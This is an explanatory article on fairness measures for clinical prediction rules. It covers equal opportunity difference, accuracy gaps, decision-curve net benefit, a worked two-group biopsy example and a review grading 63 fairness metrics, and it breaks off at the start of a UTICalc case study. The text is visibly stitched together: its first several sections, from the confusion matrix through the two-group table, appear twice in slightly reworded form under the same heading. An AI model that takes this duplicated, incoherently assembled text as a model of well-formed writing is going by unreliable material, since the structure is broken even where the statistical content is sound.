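# Equal opportunity difference, accuracy gaps and subgroup net benefit in clinical decision rules

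## Decision thresholds, confusion matrices and the three measures

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now or will develop it within a stated period. Doctors use such models to help decide whom to biopsy, start on a statin or send for a scan. Because a probability alone doesn't determine what to do, a clinic also needs a clinical decision rule, which recommends an action when a patient's predicted risk reaches a set value called the decision threshold, written t. If t is 10%, the rule recommends a biopsy for a man with a 12% predicted risk of aggressive prostate cancer but not for a man with an 8% risk.

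Every clinical decision rule misses some patients who have the disease and sends some who don't for procedures they don't need. To study whether these mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others, fairness researchers mostly use three kinds of measure. Equal opportunity difference compares the share of sick patients the rule finds in each group. The accuracy gap compares the share of all patients it classifies correctly. Net benefit, which comes from decision theory, is the number of cases found minus the number of needless interventions, with the interventions scaled down to reflect how much less they matter. These measures can rank two groups in opposite orders for the same rule.

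### Four outcomes for a patient

Suppose a clinic applies a rule to N patients and later learns which of them had the condition. Their counts fill a confusion matrix. For the biopsy rule it looks like this:

| | Has aggressive cancer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at or above t: biopsy | True positive (TP): cancer found while treatment can help | False positive (FP): needless biopsy |
| Risk below t: no biopsy | False negative (FN): missed cancer | True negative (TN): rightly left alone |

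When people call a rule unsafe, they are usually thinking of false negatives, in which, for example, a man with a lethal cancer goes home reassured. But false positives cause harm too. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) notes that a prostate biopsy is invasive and painful and brings a risk of sepsis. A biopsy for skin cancer is much less serious.

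The same cell can also mean different things under different rules. Vickers and his co-authors mention palliative surgery for advanced cancer, where the model predicts death within three months and the doctor *withholds* the operation from patients at high risk. A false positive is then someone who would have lived past three months but goes without surgery because of a wrong prediction. Anyone comparing error rates between groups therefore has to settle first which cell contains the patients who are harmed.

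Three rates summarise the matrix:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Prevalence, π = (TP + FN) / N

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, which equals one minus specificity. If a clinic lowers the threshold, both rates normally rise and neither can fall, because the rule still flags everyone it flagged before and usually flags others too.

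### Equal opportunity difference and equalised odds

The equal opportunity difference is one group's sensitivity minus the reference group's, so its sign depends on which group is the reference. If a rule finds 60% of the cases in group B and 80% in group A, the difference is −20 percentage points with A as the reference. A difference of zero means that the rule finds the same share of sick patients in both groups.

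Equalised odds is a stricter requirement, under which sensitivity and the false positive rate must both be the same in every group. Write Ŷ = 1 for a flagged patient, Y for the true condition (1 if present, 0 if not) and G for the group. Then equalised odds holds when

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1.

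Both definitions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, a machine learning paper whose case study is credit scores. They criticized demographic parity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. They objected that a lender could meet that standard by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and that even a perfect predictor would fail it wherever the groups default at different rates. Their own criterion conditions on the true outcome, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it. They thought of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and argued that people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting the loan.

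In medicine, Y = 1 usually means having the disease, which is not an advantage. The analogy with lending still holds if the intervention is seen as the benefit, because sick patients have a claim to a biopsy much as reliable borrowers have a claim to credit. The analogy weakens as the intervention becomes harsher. If treatment is toxic, the people with most to lose include healthy patients whom the rule flags by mistake, and the equal opportunity difference excludes them.

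Hardt and colleagues noted two further limits. First, a rule that flags everyone or no one trivially satisfies equalised odds, so equal error rates are no evidence that a rule does any good. Second, they proved that quite different causal stories, including some that most people would not consider equally fair, can produce exactly the same joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. A gap in sensitivity shows that a rule misses a larger share of the sick in one group, but not why.

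### Accuracy gap

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the rule classifies correctly, and the accuracy gap is the difference in that share between two groups:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

The second form shows that accuracy depends on prevalence. Two groups with the same sensitivity and false positive rate will still differ in accuracy if the disease is more common in one of them, unless sensitivity equals specificity. When the disease is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the rule classifies people without the disease. For example, a rule that flags no one is 95% accurate in a group with 5% prevalence.

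Accuracy also weights a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equally, since each lowers it by 1/N. Few doctors would accept equal weights, and those who did would have no reason to biopsy a man at 12% risk, because equal weights imply a threshold of 50%. This follows from the net benefit formula.

### Net benefit

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace the idea of weighting the two errors to C. S. Peirce, who in 1884 proposed scoring a method of prediction by its average profit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the idea into a practical tool for clinical models. They started from the premise that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment already reflects how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative, so neither error needs a separate value.

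To see how, give each of the four outcomes a utility, meaning a number for how good it is for the patient:

- a for a true positive
- b for a false positive
- c for a false negative
- d for a true negative

(Some later papers, Rousson and Zumbrunn's among them, use the same four letters for the proportions of patients in the four cells, which is a trap for anyone reading across the literature.)

Take a patient whose probability of disease is p. If the doctor acts, the expected utility is pa + (1 − p)b. If the doctor does not act, it is pc + (1 − p)d. The right threshold is the probability at which the two come out equal, since above it acting is better and below it waiting is better. Setting p = t gives

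ta + (1 − t)b = tc + (1 − t)d

t(a − c) = (1 − t)(d − b)

t / (1 − t) = (d − b) / (a − c)

Here a − c is what a sick patient gains from the intervention, and so what a missed case loses, while d − b is what a healthy patient loses by having it. The odds at the threshold equal (d − b)/(a − c). At t = 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so one missed case counts as much as nine needless interventions. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, nine of them needless. At 20% a missed case counts as much as four needless interventions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a follow-up paper from 2008, gives this figure for a man who would accept a biopsy at that risk but not below it. At 50% the two errors count equally, as they do in accuracy.

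We can check the formula against another example from the 2019 guide, in which the harms are known. A preventive drug lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes a serious side-effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it, and we count the two events as equally bad. Among people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents 0.10 heart attacks per person and causes 0.01 serious side-effects, so a − c = 0.09. Among everyone else it only causes harm, so d − b = 0.01. The ratio is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%, the same as in the guide, which uses a different method. A more effective treatment is worth giving at a lower risk. If the drug's effect doubled, a − c would be 0.19, the ratio 1/19 and the threshold 5%.

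From here it is a short step to net benefit. Over all N patients, the rule yields total utility TP·a + FP·b + FN·c + TN·d. If the clinic intervened on nobody, the true positives would become missed cases and the false positives would be left in peace, for a total of (TP + FN)c + (FP + TN)d. Subtract the second from the first and most of the terms cancel:

TP(a − c) − FP(d − b)

Now divide by N, to get a figure per patient, and by a − c, so that one case found counts as one unit. What remains is

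Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

or, written in terms of rates,

Net benefit = π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × false positive rate × t/(1 − t).

False negatives and true negatives don't appear in the net benefit formula, but they still affect the result. Prevalence is fixed, so each missed case means one fewer true positive.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases in every 100 patients with no needless interventions. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, calculate that a gain of 0.01 is equivalent to one more true positive, or (1 − t)/t fewer false positives, per 100 patients at threshold t. At a 10% threshold, that is nine fewer false positives.

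All of this depends heavily on the threshold t. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless t reflects the real harms and benefits of the action being considered. Because people disagree about t, Vickers and Elkin computed net benefit over a range of thresholds and plotted the result as a decision curve. For prostate biopsy, the range in the 2019 guide stops at 20%, on the grounds that no reasonable patient or doctor would require a higher risk before going ahead.

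Comparing groups at a single threshold t also assumes that the ratio of a − c to d − b is the same in each group. If a procedure is riskier for older patients, or a treatment works less well in one group, then the right threshold differs between groups, and a common t will give the wrong weight to one group's errors.

### Treat all, treat none, and calibration

Instead of using a rule, a clinic can always intervene on every patient ("treat all") or on none ("treat none"). A rule is worth using only if it beats both defaults. These defaults are often serious options. Urologists, for example, have routinely biopsied every man with a raised PSA, the blood marker for prostate trouble, which is a treat-all policy.

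Treating none has a net benefit of zero, because there are no true or false positives. Treating all has sensitivity 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so its net benefit is

π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) = (π − t)/(1 − t).

The net benefit of treating everyone is positive when prevalence exceeds the threshold t and negative when prevalence is below t. Treating everyone is therefore a better default than treating no one only if the average patient's risk is above t. A perfect rule finds every case and flags nobody else, so its net benefit equals the prevalence, π. No rule can exceed this, so the maximum net benefit is low in a group where the disease is rare.

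Hoessly gives a convenient way to check whether a rule beats the defaults. A rule beats treating none exactly when the disease rate among the patients it flags is above t, and it beats treating all exactly when the disease rate among the patients it does not flag is below t. Both rates can be calculated from the confusion matrix.

These conditions also explain why calibration matters. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. The derivation above assumed calibration when it equated the predicted risk at the threshold with the real probability of disease. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction from a prostate model by ten. This doesn't change the ranking of patients or any statistic that depends only on ranking. But a man whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4%, declines the biopsy and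 may be left with an aggressive cancer. In general, overestimated risks put healthy patients above the threshold and can make a rule worse than treating nobody, while underestimated risks leave sick patients below it and can make the rule worse than treating everybody.

Calibration in the population as a whole is not enough to protect each group within it. Hoessly constructs a case with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model gives half of the patients a risk of 80% and the other half a risk of 20%, and across both sexes together those figures are exactly right. Broken down by sex they are badly wrong:

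- Of the 10 men at "80%", only 40% have the disease.
- Of the 10 women at "20%", 60% have it.

Over all 100 patients, the rule's net benefit is 0.30, compared with zero for treating everyone or no one. Among the men it is −0.04, so they would do better if the clinic treated none of them. Among the women it is 0.64, but treating all of them would have given 0.68. The rule helps on average but does worse in each sex than a policy that needs no model. Hoessly built the example to make a logical point, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It is still a good reason to compute net benefit within a group, by applying the ordinary formula to that group's patients.

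### One rule, two groups

Suppose a clinic uses one rule with t = 10% in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 30 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 240 | 95 |
| True negatives | 560 | 855 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 88.5% |
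| Net benefit | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| Net benefit of treating all | 0.111 | −0.056 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.022 | 0.019 |

Group B looks worse served on sensitivity, because the rule misses two in five of its sick patients and only one in five of group A's. The equal opportunity difference is therefore −20 points for B minus A. But group A looks worse served on accuracy, which is 16.5 points higher in group B. The rule also fails both conditions of equalised odds, which requires the groups to have equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates.

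Neither the accuracy figures nor the 16.5-point gap between them shows how well the rule detects disease. If the clinic stopped using the rule and flagged nobody, accuracy would rise in both groups, to 80% in A and 95% in B, but 190 patients whose disease the rule had caught would go undetected.

Like sensitivity, net benefit is higher in group A (0.133, compared with 0.019 in group B), but mostly because group A has four times as many cases to find. Even a perfect rule could reach only 0.05 in group B, compared with 0.20 in A. The rule's improvement over the better default policy is more informative.

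In group A the better default is to treat everyone. Compared with that, the rule avoids 560 needless interventions, equivalent to about 62 cases at nine to one, but misses 40 cases, for a net gain of 22 per 1,000 (0.022). In group B the better default is to treat no one. Compared with that, the rule finds 30 cases but adds 95 needless interventions, equivalent to about 10.6 cases, for a net gain of 19 per 1,000 (0.019). The rule is therefore worth roughly the same to a patient in either group, despite a 20-point gap in sensitivity and a 16.5-point gap in accuracy in the opposite direction.

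That near-equality depends on comparing the rule with the best the clinic could do without it, which may not be what the clinic does now. If the clinic currently treats nobody in either group, the rule adds 0.133 to net benefit in group A and 0.019 in group B. If it treats everybody, the gains are 0.022 and 0.075, so group B benefits more. A perfect rule would add 0.089 to the better default in group A and 0.050 in group B, so the actual rule achieves 25% of the possible improvement in A and 39% in B. I don't think any of these baselines is correct for every purpose.

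## Decision thresholds, confusion matrices and the three measures

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one within a stated period. Doctors consult these models when deciding whom to biopsy, start on a statin or send for a scan. Because a probability alone doesn't determine what to do, a clinic also needs a clinical decision rule, which recommends an action when a patient's predicted risk reaches a set value, the decision threshold, written t. If t is 10%, the rule recommends a biopsy for a man with a 12% predicted risk of aggressive prostate cancer but not for a man with an 8% risk.

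Every clinical decision rule misses some patients who have the disease and sends some who don't have it for procedures they don't need. Fairness researchers use three measures to check whether these mistakes fall more heavily on some groups of patients than on others. Equal opportunity difference compares the share of sick patients the rule finds in each group. The accuracy gap compares the share of all patients it classifies correctly. Net benefit, which comes from decision theory, is the number of cases found minus the number of needless interventions, with the interventions scaled down to reflect how much less each one matters than a case found. These measures can rank two groups in opposite orders for the same rule.

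### Four outcomes for a patient

Suppose a clinic applies a rule to N patients and later learns which of them had the condition. Their counts fill a confusion matrix. For the biopsy rule it looks like this:

| | Has aggressive cancer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at or above t: biopsy | True positive (TP): cancer found while treatment can help | False positive (FP): needless biopsy |
| Risk below t: no biopsy | False negative (FN): missed cancer | True negative (TN): rightly left alone |

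When people call a rule unsafe, they usually mean that it produces false negatives, such as a man with a lethal cancer who goes home reassured. But false positives also harm patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) notes that a prostate biopsy is invasive and painful and carries a risk of sepsis. A biopsy for skin cancer is a much more minor procedure.

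The same cell can also mean different things under different rules. Vickers and colleagues mention palliative surgery for advanced cancer, where the model predicts death within three months and the doctor *withholds* the operation from patients at high risk. A false positive is then someone who would have lived past three months but goes without surgery because the prediction was wrong. So anyone comparing error rates between groups first has to settle which cell holds the patients who come to harm.

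Three rates summarise the matrix:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Prevalence, π = (TP + FN) / N

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule flags. The false positive rate, which equals one minus specificity, is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags. If a clinic lowers the threshold, both rates normally rise and neither can fall, because the rule flags more patients both with and without the condition.

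### Equal opportunity difference and equalised odds

The equal opportunity difference is one group's sensitivity minus the reference group's, so its sign depends on which group is the reference. If a rule finds 60% of the cases in group B and 80% in group A, the difference is −20 percentage points with A as the reference. A difference of zero means that the rule finds the same share of cases in both groups.

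Equalised odds is a stricter requirement, under which sensitivity and the false positive rate must both be the same in every group. Write Ŷ = 1 for a flagged patient, Y for the true condition (1 if present, 0 if not) and G for the group. Then equalised odds holds when

Equalized odds requires that patients with the same true outcome Y have the same probability of a positive prediction (Ŷ = 1) in both groups, G = 0 and G = 1: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

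Equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1.

Both definitions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, a machine learning paper whose case study is credit scores. They argued against demographic parity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. They objected that a lender could meet that standard by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and that the standard would forbid even a perfect predictor wherever the groups default at different rates. Their own criterion conditions on the true outcome, so it always permits the perfect predictor. They treated Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and argued that people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting the loan.

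In medicine, Y = 1 usually means having the disease, which is not an advantage. The analogy with lending still holds if the intervention is seen as the benefit, since sick patients have a claim on a biopsy much as reliable borrowers have a claim on credit. The analogy weakens as the intervention gets harsher. If treatment is toxic, the people with most to lose include healthy patients whom the rule flags by mistake, and the equal opportunity difference does not count them.

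Hardt and colleagues acknowledged limits to their criteria. A rule that flags everyone or no one trivially satisfies equalised odds, so equal error rates are no evidence that a rule does any good. They also proved that quite different causal explanations, including ones whose fairness most people would judge differently, can produce exactly the same joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. A gap in sensitivity therefore shows that a rule misses a larger share of sick patients in one group, but it doesn't show why.

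### Accuracy gap

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the rule classifies correctly, and the accuracy gap is the difference in that share between two groups:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

The second form includes prevalence, so two groups with identical sensitivity and identical false positive rates will still differ in accuracy if the disease is more common in one of them, unless sensitivity equals specificity. Where the disease is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the rule classifies people without it, so a rule that flags no one is 95% accurate in a group with 5% prevalence.

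The other problem with accuracy is that a missed cancer and a needless biopsy each lower it by 1/N. Few doctors would consider these errors equally bad, and those who did would have no reason to biopsy a man at 12% risk, because equal weights imply a threshold of 50% in the net benefit formula.

### Net benefit

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace the idea of weighting the two errors to C. S. Peirce, who in 1884 proposed scoring a method of prediction by its average profit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the idea into a practical tool for clinical models. They reasoned that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment already reflects how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative, so analysts don't need to assign a separate value to either error.

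To see how, give each of the four outcomes a utility, meaning a number for how good it is for the patient:

- a for a true positive
- b for a false positive
- c for a false negative
- d for a true negative

(Some later papers, Rousson and Zumbrunn's among them, use the same four letters for the proportions of patients in the four cells, which is a trap for anyone reading across the literature.)

Take a patient whose probability of disease is p. If the doctor acts, the expected utility is pa + (1 − p)b. If the doctor does not act, it is pc + (1 − p)d. The right threshold is the probability at which the two come out equal, since above it acting is better and below it waiting is better. Setting p = t gives

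ta + (1 − t)b = tc + (1 − t)d

t(a − c) = (1 − t)(d − b)

t / (1 − t) = (d − b) / (a − c)

Here a − c is what a sick patient gains from the intervention, and so loses if the case is missed, while d − b is what a healthy patient loses by having it. The odds at the threshold equal the second divided by the first. At t = 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so one missed case counts as much as nine needless interventions. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which means accepting nine needless ones. At 20% a missed case counts as much as four needless interventions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a follow-up paper from 2008, gives this figure for a man who would accept a biopsy at that risk but not below it. At 50% the two errors count equally, as they do in accuracy.

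A second example from the 2019 guide specifies the harms, so it can be used to check the formula. A preventive drug lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes a serious side-effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it, and the two events are equally bad. Among people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents 0.10 events per person and causes 0.01, so a − c = 0.09. Among everyone else it prevents none and causes 0.01, so d − b = 0.01. The ratio is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%, which matches the answer the guide reaches by a different method. A more effective treatment is worth giving at a lower risk. If the drug's effect doubled, a − c would be 0.19, the ratio 1/19 and the threshold 5%.

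From here it is a short step to net benefit. Over all N patients, the rule yields total utility TP·a + FP·b + FN·c + TN·d. If the clinic intervened on nobody, the true positives would become missed cases and the false positives would go undisturbed, for a total of (TP + FN)c + (FP + TN)d. Subtract this from the rule's total and most of the terms cancel:

TP(a − c) − FP(d − b)

Now divide by N, to get a figure per patient, and by a − c, so that one case found counts as one unit. What remains is

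Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

or, in terms of rates,

Net benefit = π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × false positive rate × t/(1 − t).

The net benefit formula omits false negatives and true negatives but still accounts for them indirectly. The numbers of patients with and without the disease are fixed, so each missed case means one fewer true positive, and each true negative means one fewer false positive.

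Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases in every 100 patients with no needless interventions. Millard and Flach (2025) calculate in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* that, for every 100 patients, a gain of 0.01 is equivalent to one more true positive or (1 − t)/t fewer false positives, which is nine fewer at a threshold t of 10%.

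All of this depends heavily on the threshold t. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, warns that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold is based on the real harms and benefits of the action. To address disagreement about t, Vickers and Elkin computed net benefit over a range of thresholds and plotted it as a decision curve. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because, they argue, no reasonable patient or doctor would require a higher risk before proceeding with the biopsy.

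Comparing groups at a single t also assumes that the ratio of a − c to d − b is the same in each group. If a procedure is riskier for older patients, or a treatment works less well in one group, the right threshold differs between groups, and a common t will give the wrong weight to one group's errors.

### Treat all, treat none, and calibration

A clinic can always intervene on every patient (treat all) or on none (treat none), so a decision rule is worth using only if it beats both defaults. Both are often serious options. For example, urologists have routinely followed a treat-all policy by biopsying every man with a raised PSA, a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer.

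Treating none has a net benefit of zero, because there are no true or false positives. Treating all has sensitivity 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so its net benefit is

π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) = (π − t)/(1 − t).

The net benefit of treating everyone is positive when prevalence exceeds the threshold t and negative when prevalence is lower, so treating everyone is a better default than treating no one only if the average patient's risk is above t. A perfect rule finds every case and flags nobody else, so its net benefit equals the prevalence, π. No rule can exceed this value, so the maximum net benefit is low in a group in which the disease is rare.

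Hoessly gives an easy way to check from the confusion matrix whether a rule beats the defaults. The rule beats treating none exactly when the disease rate among the patients it flags is above t, and it beats treating all exactly when the disease rate among the patients it does not flag is below t.

A model that scores well on conventional measures of accuracy can still fail this test. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model with six predictors to data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The model had a higher net benefit than both defaults at thresholds between roughly 15% and 50%. They then used a single cut-off of 30.6%, which maximised sensitivity plus specificity, for every threshold t. Net benefit quickly fell below the defaults as t moved away from 30.6%, so the cut-off was optimal for few doctors other than those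 whose own threshold was near 30%.

The same conditions explain why calibration matters so much. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. The derivation above assumed calibration when it equated the predicted risk at the threshold with the real probability of disease. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction from a prostate model by ten. This changes neither the ranking of patients nor any statistic that depends only on ranking, but a man whose risk is 40% is now told that it is 4%, and he declines the biopsy. In general, overestimating risk puts healthy patients above the threshold and can make a rule worse than treating nobody, while underestimating it leaves sick patients below the threshold and can make the rule worse than treating everybody.

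Calibration in the whole population is not enough to protect each group within it. Hoessly constructs a case with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model gives half of the patients a risk of 80% and the other half a risk of 20%. These figures are exactly right across both sexes but badly wrong within each. Of the 10 men given a risk of 80%, only 40% have the disease, while of the 10 women given a risk of 20%, 60% have it.

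The rule's net benefit is 0.30 over all 100 patients, compared with zero for treating everyone or treating no one. Among the men it is −0.04, so they would do better if the clinic treated none of them. Among the women it is 0.64, but treating all of them would have given 0.68. The rule helps on average but does worse in each sex than a policy that needs no model. Hoessly built the example to make a logical point, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It is still a good reason to compute net benefit within a group, by applying the ordinary formula to that group's patients.

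### One rule, two groups

Suppose a clinic uses one rule with t = 10% in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 30 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 240 | 95 |
| True negatives | 560 | 855 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 88.5% |
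| Net benefit | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| Net benefit of treating all | 0.111 | −0.056 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.022 | 0.019 |

Group B looks worse served on sensitivity, because the rule misses 40% of its sick patients and 20% of group A's. The equal opportunity difference (B minus A) is therefore −20 percentage points. However, accuracy is 16.5 percentage points higher in group B, so group A looks worse served on that measure. The rule meets neither condition of equalised odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates.

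The accuracy figures can mislead. If the clinic stopped using the rule and flagged nobody, accuracy would rise to 80% in group A and 95% in group B, but 190 patients whose disease the rule had caught would go undetected. The 16.5-point accuracy gap doesn't measure how well the rule detects disease.

Group B also has the lower net benefit, 0.019 compared with 0.133 in group A, mostly because disease is four times as common in A. Even a perfect rule could reach only 0.05 in B, compared with 0.20 in A. The net benefit that the rule adds over the better default policy is more informative.

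In group A, the better default is to treat everyone. Compared with that, the rule spares 560 people a needless intervention but misses 40 cases. At nine needless interventions to one case, the 560 are equivalent to about 62 cases, so the net gain is 22 per 1,000. In group B, the better default is to treat no one. Compared with that, the rule finds 30 cases but leads to 95 needless interventions, equivalent to about 10.6 cases, so the net gain is 19 per 1,000. The rule therefore benefits patients in the two groups almost equally, despite a 20-point gap in sensitivity and a 16.5-point gap in accuracy in the opposite direction.

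That near-equality comes from comparing the rule with the best the clinic could do without it, which may not be what the clinic does now. If the clinic currently treats nobody in either group, the rule adds a net benefit of 0.133 for group A and 0.019 for group B. If it currently treats everybody, the gains are 0.022 and 0.075, so group B gains more. An analyst who reports a gain in net benefit by group therefore has to name the policy that the rule would replace.

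Lowering the threshold for group B until its sensitivity reached 80% would bring the equal opportunity difference to zero, but if the model is calibrated in B, it would also reduce B's net benefit. The clinic would find 10 more cases, which are worth at most 90 needless interventions. Everyone below the current threshold has a risk under 10%, so finding each extra case would take more than nine needless interventions on average. The clinic could also bring the difference to zero by raising the threshold for A until sensitivity there fell to 60%. Then 40 more sick patients in A would go undetected and nobody in B would gain anything. This is called levelling down, because it reaches equality by making the better-served group worse off.

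The unequal error rates suit the two groups fairly well. If A had B's sensitivity and false positive rate and B had A's, net benefit would fall in both groups, from 0.133 to 0.111 in A, which is no better than treating everyone, and from 0.019 to 0.008 in B. Groups with different risk distributions will generally have different error rates under the same threshold, and a good rule should produce some of that difference. Group B may still have a legitimate complaint, because the model may lack predictors that would identify B's cases, and a better model might find more of them without adding unnecessary interventions.

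### What a review of 63 fairness metrics concluded

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*), Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature to establish which fairness metrics exist and when to use them. They searched five databases for work published between 2014 and 2024, screened 820 records and followed up citations. They ended up with 42 papers and 63 distinct metrics, only 19 of which originated in health care.

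Of the 63 measures, 26 apply a threshold and compare performance between groups. Eighteen of these are partial measures, which use only part of the confusion matrix, as the equal opportunity difference does. Seven are summary measures, such as the accuracy gap, which use all of it. One, the subgroup net benefit (sNB) of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, measures clinical utility. It adds to the ordinary net benefit formula a term for the group's disease burden and a weight for how well the treatment works. All 26 depend on the recorded outcome being correct about who was sick, which is sometimes a large assumption.

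The reviewers sorted the metrics into three grades: recommended under stated conditions, use with caution, and inadvisable. They put the equal opportunity difference in the middle grade. Researchers may use it if they also report the difference in false positive rates, and if sensitivity and the false positive rate both matter for the decision. The reviewers' reasons for caution include that people often choose thresholds arbitrarily and that each of these rates is improper on its own. The review's glossary defines a metric as proper when its expected value is optimal only for the correct model. Sensitivity doesn't meet this definition, because a rule that flags everyone scores 100%. The advice to report the two rates together is sound. In the example above, they show that the rule flags both sick and healthy people less often in group B.

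The reviewers call equalised odds inadvisable, although it is widely used. They find it unclear how to combine two gaps into a single number, and the same example shows the problem. Group B's sensitivity and false positive rate are both 20 points lower than A's, so the average absolute gap is 20 points. If B's false positive rate were instead 20 points higher, the average would still be 20, but the rule would be worse for B on both measures. They add that equalised odds conflicts with other reasonable demands. When prevalence differs between groups, a rule generally cannot satisfy equalised odds and also have the same proportion of flagged patients be sick in each group.

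The accuracy gap is no better. Matos and colleagues grade it inadvisable because it depends on a single threshold, it does not distinguish between types of error, and flawed models can score higher than robust ones. The rule that flags nobody is an example of the last problem, since it gains accuracy in both groups.

The review recommends subgroup net benefit where clinical utility gives a clear rationale for it. The reasons given are that the measure reflects both discrimination (how well a model separates the sick from the healthy) and calibration, and that it allows each group its own prevalence. The review also states that the measure needs further empirical evaluation, and bases its account of the measure on one preprint. Elsewhere, the review suggests that decision curves for each subgroup could be of substantial value, which comes closer to endorsing ordinary net benefit within a group,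 but it gives no separate grade for that.

These grades come from a qualitative appraisal. The reviewers did not compare the metrics on simulated or real patients, and they leave that to future work. Van Calster also co-wrote the 2019 guide to decision curves, so the preference for clinical utility is not wholly disinterested. Anyone can check the case against the accuracy gap by redoing the arithmetic, without relying on the reviewers' authority. The case for sNB is weaker and depends on how the measure behaves with real data.

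Matos and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though the groups are often small. Group B has only 50 sick patients. If the table came from a real sample, a 95% interval for B's sensitivity would run from roughly 46% to 74%, and the 20-point difference from A could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. The gains over the default policies would be no more certain, with intervals of about 0.009 to 0.036 in A and 0.009 to 0.030 in B. Vickers and colleagues play down the need for such intervals, arguing that someone choosing between two bus routes home should take the one that has been faster on average, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That is a good argument about choosing between policies for the same patients, but it doesn't carry over to the claim that a rule serves one group worse than another,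 because a small sample can show a difference that doesn't exist in the wider population.

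## Urinary infection in young children: equal opportunity against expected utility

UTICalc is an online calculator from the University of Pittsburgh that estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Its developers removed race from it in 2022. In 2026 a team that included the lead developer compared the versions with and without race. The gap in sensitivity between Black and nonblack children was smaller in the version without race, but a measure the team built from the expected consequences of treatment did not differ significantly between the versions. The team concluded that fairer predictions need not bring fairer outcomes. That is true in principle, but UTICalc is weak evidence for it.

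### How the calculator lost race as a predictor

Fever is often the only sign of a urinary infection in a baby, and a doctor needs a urine sample to confirm one. Babies can't produce a sample on request, so someone usually has to pass a catheter into the bladder. Nader Shaikh, the Pittsburgh paediatrician who led the work on UTICalc, called the procedure traumatic in an interview for *How scientists are subtracting race from medical risk calculators* (Madhusoodanan, 2021). Only about 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have a urinary infection, so if doctors catheterised them all, they would find no infection in most.

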